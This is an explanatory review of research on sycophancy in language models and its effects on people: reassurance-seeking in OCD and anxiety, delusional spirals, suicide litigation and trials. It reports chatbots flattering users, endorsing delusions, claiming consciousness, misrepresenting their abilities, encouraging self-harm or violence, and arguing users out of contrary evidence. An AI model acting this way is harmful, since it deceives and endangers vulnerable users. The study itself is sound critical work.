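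Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 saved versions of 30 models through training. They gave each version a short moral story, supplied a verdict as though the assistant had already given it, and had the user disagree. Most of the models already tended to abandon the verdict before fine-tuning began. Later training strengthened this tendency in some models and weakened it in others, but it did determine which questions a model gave way on. Two assistants built on the same base model can therefore give way on different questions, so testing one is a poor guide to where the other is weak.

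These results weaken the popular view that human ratings create sycophancy, but they don't rule out preference training as a cause. The models that Yang's team studied had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind popular assistants. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, which could have passed on some sycophancy.

Preference training may produce sycophancy even without human raters. Developers also use language models as judges, with written instructions about what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write such instructions for 20 attractive values. The instructions for supportiveness favoured replies to users that "validate their views". After 1,000 steps of training a small Llama model, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge emphasised these values and 36.9% when it favoured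 their opposites. For supportiveness, the difference was six percentage points. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. But the experiment shows that a developer who only wants a supportive assistant could end up with a slightly more sycophantic one.

The worked example is consistent with both sets of findings, because preference training multiplies the model's starting odds. A model trained on many sympathetic replies and polite excuses may already tend to write the note before anyone rates its replies.

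### Memory and newer models

By the husband's second month with an assistant, it may have a record of him. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and found that they can make an assistant more sycophantic.

Memory systems save short facts from each conversation and insert the relevant ones into later conversations. For the husband, a system might save that he calls his manager a bully and dreads Mondays. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as a stored belief or trait inappropriately influencing an answer that should have been neutral. If he asked whether a written warning was fair, the saved remark about his manager could influence the answer in this way.

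In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how real conversation histories affect sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked the researchers' chatbot their ordinary questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then gave five models either these histories or memory profiles drawn from them, and asked for advice on personal disputes. Memory profiles increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

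The Meta study covered more models but used invented users. A one-paragraph profile placed just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A long personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by about two points, whereas a long run of science and coding questions slightly reduced it, so length alone didn't explain the increase. In 2025, OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

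Differences between models were larger than the average effect of a profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. The newest models they tested included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Anthropic reports that its later Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising. That side effect matters for someone like the husband, because a lecture about honesty may send him to another chatbot. The relatives in the CRAFT trials learned to stay warm while they stopped covering up.

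All these tests score single replies, so they show that an assistant with a profile of the user may agree too readily, but not whether it agrees more as months pass.

### The wife and the model compared

The wife rings her husband's employer because it ends the quarrel. An assistant writes the note because training made that reply likely, either through ratings or through the examples it learned to imitate. Where ratings are responsible, an immediate reward shaped the assistant's behaviour, as it did the wife's, and the later harm did not. This explains how an assistant can help keep a problem going without anyone intending it.

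If the comparison is right, assistants, like relatives, should also give way more often to people who don't want to hear disagreement. In the Meta study, the 14 models, when given no profile, agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who signalled that they were closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of messages from users who were open to it.

The comparison explains much less about how the behaviour develops within one relationship. The wife may give way sooner each Monday. An assistant's memory may give it more information to use, but the husband's relief doesn't train it to give way sooner the next week unless the company later uses his ratings. The closest parallel to the wife's worry about the rent is the company's own interest, since, as Yang and colleagues point out, developers tend to benefit when a sycophantic model keeps people using it.

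The wife can also learn from what happens later, and may stop making the phone calls after the final warning arrives in June. The assistant will go on writing notes unless its developers find out about the harm and change the training. But they can change the assistant for all its users at once. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, while a therapist using CRAFT may spend weeks helping one relative stop making such calls.

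## People with OCD or anxiety who ask a chatbot for reassurance

Suppose the girl who used to ask her father about the front door is now 19 and lives in a student flat. She still has OCD, and at midnight she starts to doubt that she locked up. She doesn't want to wake her father, so she describes her evening to a chatbot, which replies that she almost certainly turned the key. Her fear fades, but at quarter past twelve she asks again. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) calls this digital accommodation, because the chatbot does what her father used to do. People with OCD report such exchanges, but there is much less evidence that the exchanges keep the disorder going.

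### Sparing the family

In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from an OCD forum on Reddit, most of them from 2025. In 35 posts, people described obsessions about AI, such as the fear that a teacher would falsely accuse them of cheating with it. In 31, they described using AI to carry out compulsions. Other discussion appeared in 38 posts, including warnings to stop asking ChatGPT for reassurance. A few posts fell into more than one group.

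The posters' compulsions were asking for reassurance, confessing, and handing over decisions. One person kept asking a chatbot about a possible pregnancy. Another, aged 23, had asked ChatGPT what to study and what to do in old age. Many posters used the clinical word "reassurance" and wanted advice on how to stop, so they knew what they were doing but still found it hard to resist.

Some had turned to a chatbot to spare the people around them. The 23-year-old expected that they would otherwise keep asking their parents. Another poster suspected that their friends thought they were better because the questions had stopped, when they were now sending the same thoughts to ChatGPT. This could mislead a therapist too. If the student stops ringing her father at midnight, his score on a family accommodation questionnaire will fall, whether she has recovered or is seeking reassurance elsewhere.

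The chatbots behaved inconsistently. One poster said that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions, while another said that AI had encouraged their compulsions. Some came across reassurance unintentionally, in the AI answers that now appear in web searches. *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026) tested four models on 360 reassurance-seeking posts. An AI judge rated 68% to 98% of replies as too certain, depending on the model. Users who sometimes get answers and sometimes get refusals receive intermittent reinforcement.

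Barkhuff concludes that chatbots in their present form harm people with OCD. The forum posts in the study show that some people believe a chatbot has harmed them, but they can't show how common this is. Barkhuff, working alone, coded the first 100 relevant search results, and people who are happy with a chatbot have less reason to ask a forum for help. Even in this sample, one poster wrote that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral.

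### Two years with ChatGPT

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes how the habit grew in one patient, "Hailey". She was in her mid-twenties and had depression and generalised anxiety disorder, which involves persistent worry about many things. Medication and therapy controlled her symptoms fairly well. She had friends and a job, and had written her university essays without AI.

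In the summer of 2024, Hailey's boss recommended ChatGPT for emails to customers. Over the next two years, she came to use it for about 90% of her professional emails, often through several drafts. She would ask whether a message sounded aggressive, change it, and ask, "How about now?" She also uploaded conversations with men she was dating to find out what they meant or whether they were losing interest. She asked ChatGPT to predict whether she would get into graduate school and, after a breakup, whether she and her ex-boyfriend would get back together.

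She used ChatGPT more when she was uncertain. She turned to it several times a day during the applications and the breakup, but could go days without it when life was calmer. She didn't use it to choose presents or plan birthday celebrations, where she trusted her own judgement. This suggests she wanted to relieve doubt as well as save time, although some uses, such as summarising long texts, began as a convenience.

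Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter, so she told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers. This instruction gave her something new to seek reassurance about, and she asked, "Are you just saying that?" When an answer began with a warning that it would be hard to read, she found it more believable, but she kept checking.

She eventually told her therapist that she was worried about becoming dependent on ChatGPT. Asking it for admissions predictions made her more distressed, yet she found it hard to stop. She used to write essays in a few hours, but now she couldn't write a sentence. When the therapist asked whether she had lost her ability or her confidence, she decided it was mostly confidence, and that she could learn to manage without ChatGPT again.

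Armstrong doesn't report whether she did. The report gives no standardised measurements or results of treatment for her ChatGPT use, and it can't establish that ChatGPT reduced her confidence. Hailey had doubted her judgement for years, and rejection by a school or a boyfriend could make anyone less confident. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worsening mental health. So for many people, heavy use may be more a result of anxiety than a cause.

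### What a chatbot removes

In *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, Ashley Golden and the Stanford psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude proposed one account of how chatbots could make anxiety worse. According to Wang's summary, general-purpose chatbots can reinforce avoidance, reassurance seeking, difficulty tolerating uncertainty and compulsions to know. These are closely related because the person is often avoiding the doubt itself. The student avoids lying in bed unsure about the door, and Hailey avoided waiting for an admissions letter without a forecast.

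In an interview with Hepburn for *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, Aboujaoude said that once the relief from a chatbot wears off, only equally immediate reassurance calms the person. He described a perfectionist patient who used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip. With a chatbot, the patient spent ten to twelve, because he could always look for a better connection and nobody told him the route was good enough. Aboujaoude also suspects that chatbots can cause anxiety in people who never had it, but he is still trying to find out whether they do.

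Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the delay, discomfort and uncertainty that a patient's surroundings must leave in place if she is to learn from exposure. The amount of friction depends on how quickly an answer arrives, how fully it settles the doubt, how closely it fits her particular fear, how much effort it takes to get, and how often she can get it. They propose three ways a chatbot could reduce this friction.

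Zaboski and colleagues think a chatbot's answer may be an exaggerated form of ordinary reassurance, like the oversized painted beak that herring gull chicks peck at more than a parent's real one. A father asked for reassurance may hesitate, and his answer covers only what he knows. A chatbot can sound surer, and the user can have its answer rephrased until it matches the doubt exactly. One of Barkhuff's posters found ChatGPT harder to give up than Google because it went into the specifics. The comparison works better for questions such as "Am I a bad person?", where nobody can check and a confident tone counts for more, than for questions about a lock, which a father at home can go and look at.

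A sycophantic chatbot could also reduce friction by treating the fear as reasonable. If someone asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, it may act as if there is a danger, list remote possibilities and add soothing words. The person feels better for now but has also been told, in effect, that the fear deserved a careful answer. A therapist would instead try to arrange an experience that contradicted the fear.

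The third, digital accommodation, concerns the chatbot's role. With relatives, both tiredness and embarrassment limit the questions. Aboujaoude says that after three or four questions about the stove, a partner will stop answering and the conversation will become awkward for both people. A conversation with a chatbot doesn't become awkward in this way.

A relative can also join the treatment, as parents do in SPACE. A therapist can't recruit a chatbot this way, and a chatbot doesn't reliably detect when its answers have become part of the problem. Zaboski and colleagues note that this varies between products, and that an update can change how much certainty or flattery a chatbot provides without the patient or therapist knowing.

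More friction isn't always better, because someone who never gets an answer to anything is not in a good environment for recovery. A person who answered instantly and without limit would reduce friction just as much as a chatbot does. Zaboski and colleagues expect their account to fit OCD best. It should fit hair-pulling disorder poorly, because the relief there comes mainly from the pulling, not from what a person or chatbot says.

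### When an answer helps

The longest detailed record comes from a man with panic disorder, which causes sudden attacks of intense fear. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) examines its first author's use of ChatGPT over three years. He had 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms and used ChatGPT in 31 of them. Full panic attacks became much rarer, though he also saw a counsellor every month and took medication for most of that period.

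During one episode, his hands and feet went numb and he feared a stroke. ChatGPT explained that fast breathing can cause tingling on both sides of the body. He was calmer when the sensation returned, and doesn't remember it troubling him after autumn 2025. He could use the explanation without asking again. But the same conversation included a mention of breathing into a paper bag, which current guidance advises against.

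Answers about single readings helped less. In another episode, he measured his blood pressure more than 30 times in half an hour and reported some of the readings to ChatGPT. It first told him that one raised reading wasn't an emergency. When he wrote that a reading was "finally" normal, it pointed out that he was using the monitor to feel safe and told him to stop. The record doesn't show whether he stopped.

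Of the 636 replies with a clear purpose, 97 were mainly meant to interrupt his checking and 114 were mainly meant to reassure him. A chatbot can therefore do some of what a well-trained relative does, but not reliably. In January 2026, ChatGPT told him he could stop monitoring his blood pressure if it stayed within a given range for two or three days. He immediately asked whether it was stable now. ChatGPT said it was and gave him another set of criteria to judge it by.

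He called his friends and family much less during attacks, and felt that he was coping better while staying close to them. One of them admitted to feeling anxious when comforting him and sometimes sleeping badly for days, so the change may have helped them too. But they had also done things ChatGPT didn't, such as suggesting he take off his watch when he kept checking his heart rate. His case makes it hard to interpret fewer calls home as either recovery or concealment without knowing what else has changed.

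Other people with OCD see some use for AI if a clinician supervises it. For *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 adults in 2024, one of whom suggested that AI could write scripts for exposure exercises. The interviews mostly recorded attitudes to AI rather than experience of using a chatbot for OCD. Therapists can evidently become a source of reassurance too. Participants valued reassurance from clinicians, and one found it very comforting during a flare-up to hear from an expert that he wasn't insane.

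The comfort a chatbot gives at first may not last. A writer in Prospect found ChatGPT's sympathy hard to resist when alone and self-critical, but eventually realised it was enabling the rumination that needed to stop.

### How a clinician might detect the problem

Hours of use don't distinguish a student who uses a chatbot all afternoon for coursework from one who asks it for ten minutes every night whether the door is locked. A therapist can begin with a functional analysis of one occasion. An exposure therapist writing in the Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT* asks clients how their anxiety changed after they consulted AI, how long the relief lasted, and what happened the next day. Warning signs include asking the same question in slightly different words, asking more when distressed, and trusting one's own judgement less. The therapist had noticed the pattern in herself as a new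 mother, when she asked ChatGPT about her baby's sleep and health.

Zaboski and colleagues are developing a longer interview, the Structured Transdiagnostic Assessment of AI Relationships (STaar), which takes 20 to 30 minutes and covers five domains.

| Domain | What the interviewer rates | Sample question, some shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Using AI to express or manage feelings | What would a few days without it be like? |
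| Reassurance and checking | Using AI to settle a worry | How do you know when to stop? |
| Anthropomorphic attribution | Believing that AI has feelings or cares, and acting on that belief | Do you think it actually understands you as a person would? |
| Epistemic trust | Treating AI's answers as true and authoritative | If it and your doctor disagreed, who would you believe? |
| Displacement | Giving up people, activities or skills for AI | Has going to it meant going to people less? |

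Each domain has four items, scored from 0 to 4 and averaged. The interviewer doesn't add the domains together, because a high score for trust calls for different help from a high score for reassurance. The interviewer records time spent on AI, but it doesn't affect the scores. Separate ratings cover what AI has made possible for the person, how much it interferes with their life, and whether they hide their use. The interviewer must also ask about suicidal thoughts and distinguish them from unwanted obsessions about harm.

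The most useful way to recognize reassurance seeking is probably to look at when the person stops. Someone seeking reassurance continues until the result feels right, rather than stopping when the task is finished. Hailey could send an email once ChatGPT had corrected the spelling, but she might instead go through several versions until the tone felt safe. The same test applies to therapeutic uses, since a patient can draft a list of exposure exercises once or keep revising it until it feels "just right".

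The test isn't reliable by itself, because many people decide an ordinary letter is finished when it feels right. Zaboski and colleagues suggest three further checks for a harmless use: it leaves the feared outcome uncertain, builds a skill the person can later use without AI, and follows a plan agreed with the therapist. Asking a chatbot whether tomorrow's exposure is a good idea would fail the last check, because it replaces the plan with a second opinion.

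STaar has not yet been validated, so nobody knows whether two interviewers would give the same person similar scores or whether its five domains are distinct. The team is running a first study of both questions. For now, the interview is more useful for deciding what to ask than for measuring how ill someone is.

### Proposed treatment

Zaboski and colleagues suggest extending the usual treatment for OCD to chatbot use. The student's therapist would first explain that the chatbot's quick answers may work the way her father's used to. The student would then record each time she used it, noting what set off the worry, what she asked and how she felt afterwards. She would also practise waiting before asking, and test the belief that she has to be certain before she can sleep.

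The next steps would gradually restrict her use of the chatbot. At first she might ask one question about the door, without following up or rewording it. Later she would make small decisions before consulting the chatbot, and then without consulting it. After each step, she and the therapist would compare what she had feared with what happened. They would also watch for her taking the questions to a search engine, a forum or her father instead.

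She could also instruct the chatbot to decline reassurance and refer repeated questions back to her therapist. This is the nearest equivalent to bringing her father into treatment, but chatbots don't always follow such instructions, and she can open a new conversation without them. She may start testing whether the instruction still works, which would be another form of checking. She may also have to tell a company about her diagnosis, and a free version may not have the necessary settings. Zaboski and colleagues therefore treat the instruction as an addition to the gradual restrictions.

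The larger difficulty is that she has to enforce the limit herself. In SPACE, parents can give fewer answers even if the child objects. If she sets a rule on Tuesday afternoon and wants to break it at midnight, she can do so in a few seconds.

The therapist would leave useful habits alone. If a chatbot helps the student start essays or write to her landlord, taking that away would add a problem without treating the OCD. Nobody has yet tested whether these steps are practical, acceptable to patients or effective.

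### Predictions that could prove the idea wrong

As of September 2026, according to Zaboski and colleagues, no study had tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens what people learn from exposure therapy. They base their argument on the similarity between chatbots and accommodating relatives. For anxiety about physical illness, research has not established that AI causes the cycle of searching for symptoms and worrying more, according to *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality*.

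Zaboski and colleagues make six predictions and say what result would count against each.

| Prediction | Proposed test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The urge to ask returns sooner after a chatbot's reassurance than after a person's | Compare similar occasions in the same people's daily lives | It takes as long or longer to return after a chatbot's answer |
| Speed, certainty, fit and repeatability matter, not whether a machine answers | Vary these properties while keeping the source the same | Varying them has no effect, or the source still matters once they are equal |
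| Sycophantic answers weaken learning | During an exposure, give either a validating or a non-committal answer before the outcome | People's expectations change equally after both kinds of answer |
| Reducing chatbot reassurance helps about as much as reducing family accommodation | Randomly assign patients to exposure therapy with or without limits on AI use | The limits add no benefit |
| AI use helps to explain who improves in therapy, beyond how well they follow it | Track patients' reassurance seeking and symptoms every week | The link disappears after allowing for homework and effort in sessions |
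| The purpose of AI use predicts improvement better than the amount | Compare STaar's domains with numbers of questions and time spent | The amount predicts improvement as well or better |

The weekly tracking study would be the easiest to misread, because patients who are getting worse for some other reason will probably ask a chatbot more often. The randomised trial would avoid this problem. It would be the closest chatbot equivalent of the SPACE trial with parents, but it would need a third group, with help to reduce family accommodation, to show whether the two benefits are similar in size. It would also have to check whether patients were seeking reassurance elsewhere, since someone who stopped asking ChatGPT might start phoning her father instead.

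## Long conversations that reinforced delusions or despair

The student who asks a chatbot about her front door usually suspects that her fear is exaggerated. Someone with a delusion, a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence, has no such suspicion and may want help developing the belief more than relief from it. Since 2025, journalists and lawyers have described people who spent weeks or months developing such beliefs with a chatbot, and others who confided in one about suicide before they died.

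### What the chat logs contained

The most detailed evidence comes from the chat logs of 19 people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. Where the logs recorded the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

All 19 people, or their families, believed that a chatbot had caused psychological harm. Some answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred a few. All 19 people's logs showed signs of delusion because the researchers left out logs that showed none.

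After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another fell in love with a character from a screenplay the chatbot was helping to write. A third believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers defined 28 things a message might do and had one of Google's Gemini 3 models score every message from 0 to 10 on each. For most of the 28, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. People then labelled 560 messages without seeing the model's scores. The model agreed with their majority label 78% of the time, and nearly all its errors were false alarms. The table gives the main results for the chatbots' messages, averaged across users, and how often the people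 agreed when the model reported a match.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Matches that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user's views | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Brought in themes such as awakening or emergence | 42% | 13 of 14 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 37% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusional belief | 29% | 9 of 12 |
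| Claimed or implied feelings or consciousness | 21% | 13 of 14 |

The figure for claims of feelings is fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance may be much too high. Chatbots also encourage people who are revising for exams, and the study had no logs from users without delusions, so we can't tell whether the 65% figure for affirmation is unusual.

Romantic attachment was associated with longer conversations. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and about four times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Moore and colleagues suspect that such replies prolonged the conversations, though people in love would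 probably have talked for longer anyway. In an interview for Harrison Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026), Moore said only that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every user message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages and thoughts of hurting someone else in 82.

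After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. It encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. It did worse with violent messages, discouraging violence in only 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 33% and 17%. In one exchange, a man wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back, and described how he might take revenge afterwards.

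The percentages are less reliable than the examples. Only three users sent five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more of the violent ones, so the results mostly describe how chatbots replied to a handful of people. The researchers also used the model to label the chatbot's replies. When people checked ten replies that the model had labelled as encouraging self-harm, they agreed with the label on three, and the result was the same for violence. The true rates of encouragement may therefore be lower, although even one such reply could be disastrous.

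### How a belief could grow on both sides

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's contributions. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his team went to lunch without him and that it felt deliberate. People tend to notice evidence that fits what they already suspect, so he mentions the colleague who avoided his eye and leaves out the one who brought him coffee. The chatbot has only his account, and training on human approval has made it inclined to agree, so it replies that his suspicion makes sense.

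The chatbot's agreement looks to him like an outside opinion, and his next message is more certain. A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, which now includes his suspicion and its agreement, so the next reply is likely to go further. If he also feels that the chatbot understands him better than his colleagues do, he may talk to them less and lose the chance to find out that they simply forgot him.

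Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be stronger in people with some mental illnesses. People with psychosis, for instance, tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence and are more often isolated. Two of the researchers treat patients in British mental health clinics, where they have seen similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis or mania.

They tested the idea with simulations that began with the missed lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message. Across 300 conversations, more paranoia in a user's message predicted more in the chatbot's reply (0.45), and more in the chatbot's message predicted more in the user's reply (0.37).

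This shows that language models can push each other in this way, but the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and no person took part. The part of the theory about human minds still rests on general research into bias and on individual cases. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

### The comparison with shared delusion

The title of their paper refers to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described it in 1877. Typically, one person develops the delusion first and a close relative, who sees few other people, gradually adopts it. The traditional remedy is to separate them, because the relative's belief may fade once nobody is reinforcing it. Separation doesn't always work, and the person who had the delusion first usually needs treatment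 as well.

In most chatbot cases, the user seems more like the person who had the delusion first, so taking the chatbot away would remove the agreement but might leave the delusion. The user who thought they could see the future is more like the relative, because the chatbot's mistaken physics helped start the belief, and separation might help them more. This is only a guess based on human cases.

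Separation also works differently with software. Starting a new conversation with memory switched off removes what had been shaping the replies, whereas a relative still remembers earlier conversations. But users can undo this. One person in the chat-log study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another. Others feared that someone would erase "their" chatbot. The man who threatened the AI company believed he had already lost his, so a sudden separation may itself feed a delusion.

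### Why a careful user could still be misled

People who are neither ill nor gullible may also be at risk. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, while talking to a chatbot that is biased towards validating the user's claims. Even this ideal user could become dangerously confident in a false belief. The problem remained when the chatbot never invented facts, and when the user knew it might be sycophantic.

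A simpler, invented example shows how this is possible. A man gives his new theory of physics a 50% chance of being right. A chatbot tells him ten true facts, each of which supports the theory or counts against it. An impartial chatbot would pick a supporting fact two-thirds of the time if the theory is right and one-third of the time if it is wrong, so each supporting fact should double the odds he gives the theory. A flattering chatbot picks mostly supporting facts whether or not the theory is right.

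If he takes the chatbot to be impartial, ten supporting facts in a row bring him to odds of 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024 to 1, without a single false statement. Suppose instead that he allows a 10% chance that it is a flatterer, which would always pick supporting facts. His odds after ten of them are then

(0.1 + 0.9 × (2/3)^10) / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^10) ≈ 1.16

The listener is only 54% confident, because such an unbroken run of supporting facts makes him suspect flattery. But a flatterer might pick supporting facts only 80% of the time. If the listener knows this and hears eight facts in favour and two against, the same calculation leaves him much more confident.

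| What he hears | His confidence if he assumes the chatbot is impartial | His confidence if he allows a 10% chance of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Ten supporting facts | 99.9% | 54% |
| Eight supporting facts, two opposing | 98% | 86% |

When a chatbot occasionally objects, its flattery is harder to recognise and so more persuasive to a wary user. This may be why telling a chatbot not to "sugarcoat" its answers, as Hailey did, offers little protection.

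The man in this example has no friend who knows physics and never looks anything up. Most people have other sources, which is probably one reason most heavy users don't end up like him. A model like this can show that a spiral doesn't require mental illness, but not how often real spirals happen this way.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in spring 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims of defective design, failure to warn users and wrongful death.

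The parents allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated their son from the people who loved him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* lists further allegations that ChatGPT began as a homework helper, discouraged him from telling his family about his suicidal thoughts, kept asking follow-up questions, and mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. The organisation advised the parents' lawyers, so it isn't a neutral source. Fortune (2025) reports that the parents also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

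OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

Both sides' counts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line one day and discourage a boy from talking to his mother the next, and other users' chat logs contain a similar mixture. The counts may also overlap, since a message urging him to seek help would probably mention suicide. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but also that a bad reply could do him serious harm, so it doesn't settle the dispute either.

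No court had decided between these accounts by the start of December 2026. In February, a San Francisco judge combined the case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a judge was appointed to handle them together. That ruling, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), is procedural and makes no finding about what ChatGPT did. The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

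### Where the comparison with enabling breaks down

Much of this resembles what happens in drinkers' families. The chatbots mostly agreed with users, as a drinker's wife does when she wants to avoid a quarrel. If the Raines' account is right, ChatGPT also helped their son keep his trouble within one relationship, much as families in Joan Jackson's second stage hide the drinking from outsiders. Talking at length about despair also resembles co-rumination between friends, who feel closer while one or both feel worse.

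But a relative who gives way to avoid conflict usually does as little as possible. A wife whose husband announces a new theory of physics may say that it sounds interesting and go back to her book. A chatbot in the study produced a framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user then developed with it. The chatbots also described having feelings and consciousness, and a wife keeping the peace has no reason to do anything comparable.

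Some of this may still be accommodation, because several users asked for what they got. The user with the wave theory had asked for mind-blowing insights, and another had asked the chatbot to play a prophet. A chatbot can write a physics paper on demand, which the wife can't, so when it complies with a request, it can look as if it is inventing a belief.

That explanation fails in at least one case. A user who had been discussing AI sentience showed the chatbot articles, and comments from people they knew, that contradicted its claims. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress. Enabling would have meant going along with the user's doubts, but the chatbot argued against them. It may have been keeping to the story established earlier in the conversation, as Dohnány and colleagues' account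 would predict.

Testing only whether a chatbot can disagree would therefore miss part of the problem. A test would also have to record which claims the chatbot introduced and whether it drops them when the user presents evidence against them.

### How often this happens

Neither the chat logs nor the lawsuits can show how often long conversations end in harm, because both include only people who reported harm. The study would look the same if a million other people had equally long conversations and came to no harm. Two of the 19 users in the chat logs also supplied nearly half of the messages.

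In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures indicate how many people in serious trouble may be talking to a chatbot each week, but not how many it harmed, since many would have been just as ill without it and some may have got help because of it. The estimates also depend on automated detection of rare events, where even a small rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the total.

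Health records have the opposite weakness. In a review cited by Moore and colleagues, Olsen and colleagues examined notes from a large psychiatric service and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Clinicians can record only the chatbot use they hear about, so the notes probably missed other patients. Somebody who knew each of the 38 had at least suspected a connection. But a person who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and spend all night with a chatbot, and the notes would look much the same if the chatbot had caused the mania.

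## Trials of repeated use: what weeks with an agreeable assistant do to people

Researchers can test whether chatbots change people by randomly assigning them to different ones. Large groups will be much alike at the start, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from the chatbots. Researchers can't establish this from chat logs and health records, because the people in them chose their own chatbots for their own reasons. But it would be wrong to assign someone with psychosis to a flattering chatbot, so the trials have mostly involved ordinary adults with everyday problems.

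### One conversation about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, describes two experiments with 1,604 people. It is an early version of the Stanford study that appeared in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts whose readers had voted that they did. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

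In the first experiment, 804 people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute like these. Some read an AI reply that supported them, and others read one that agreed with the forum. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about one and a half points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

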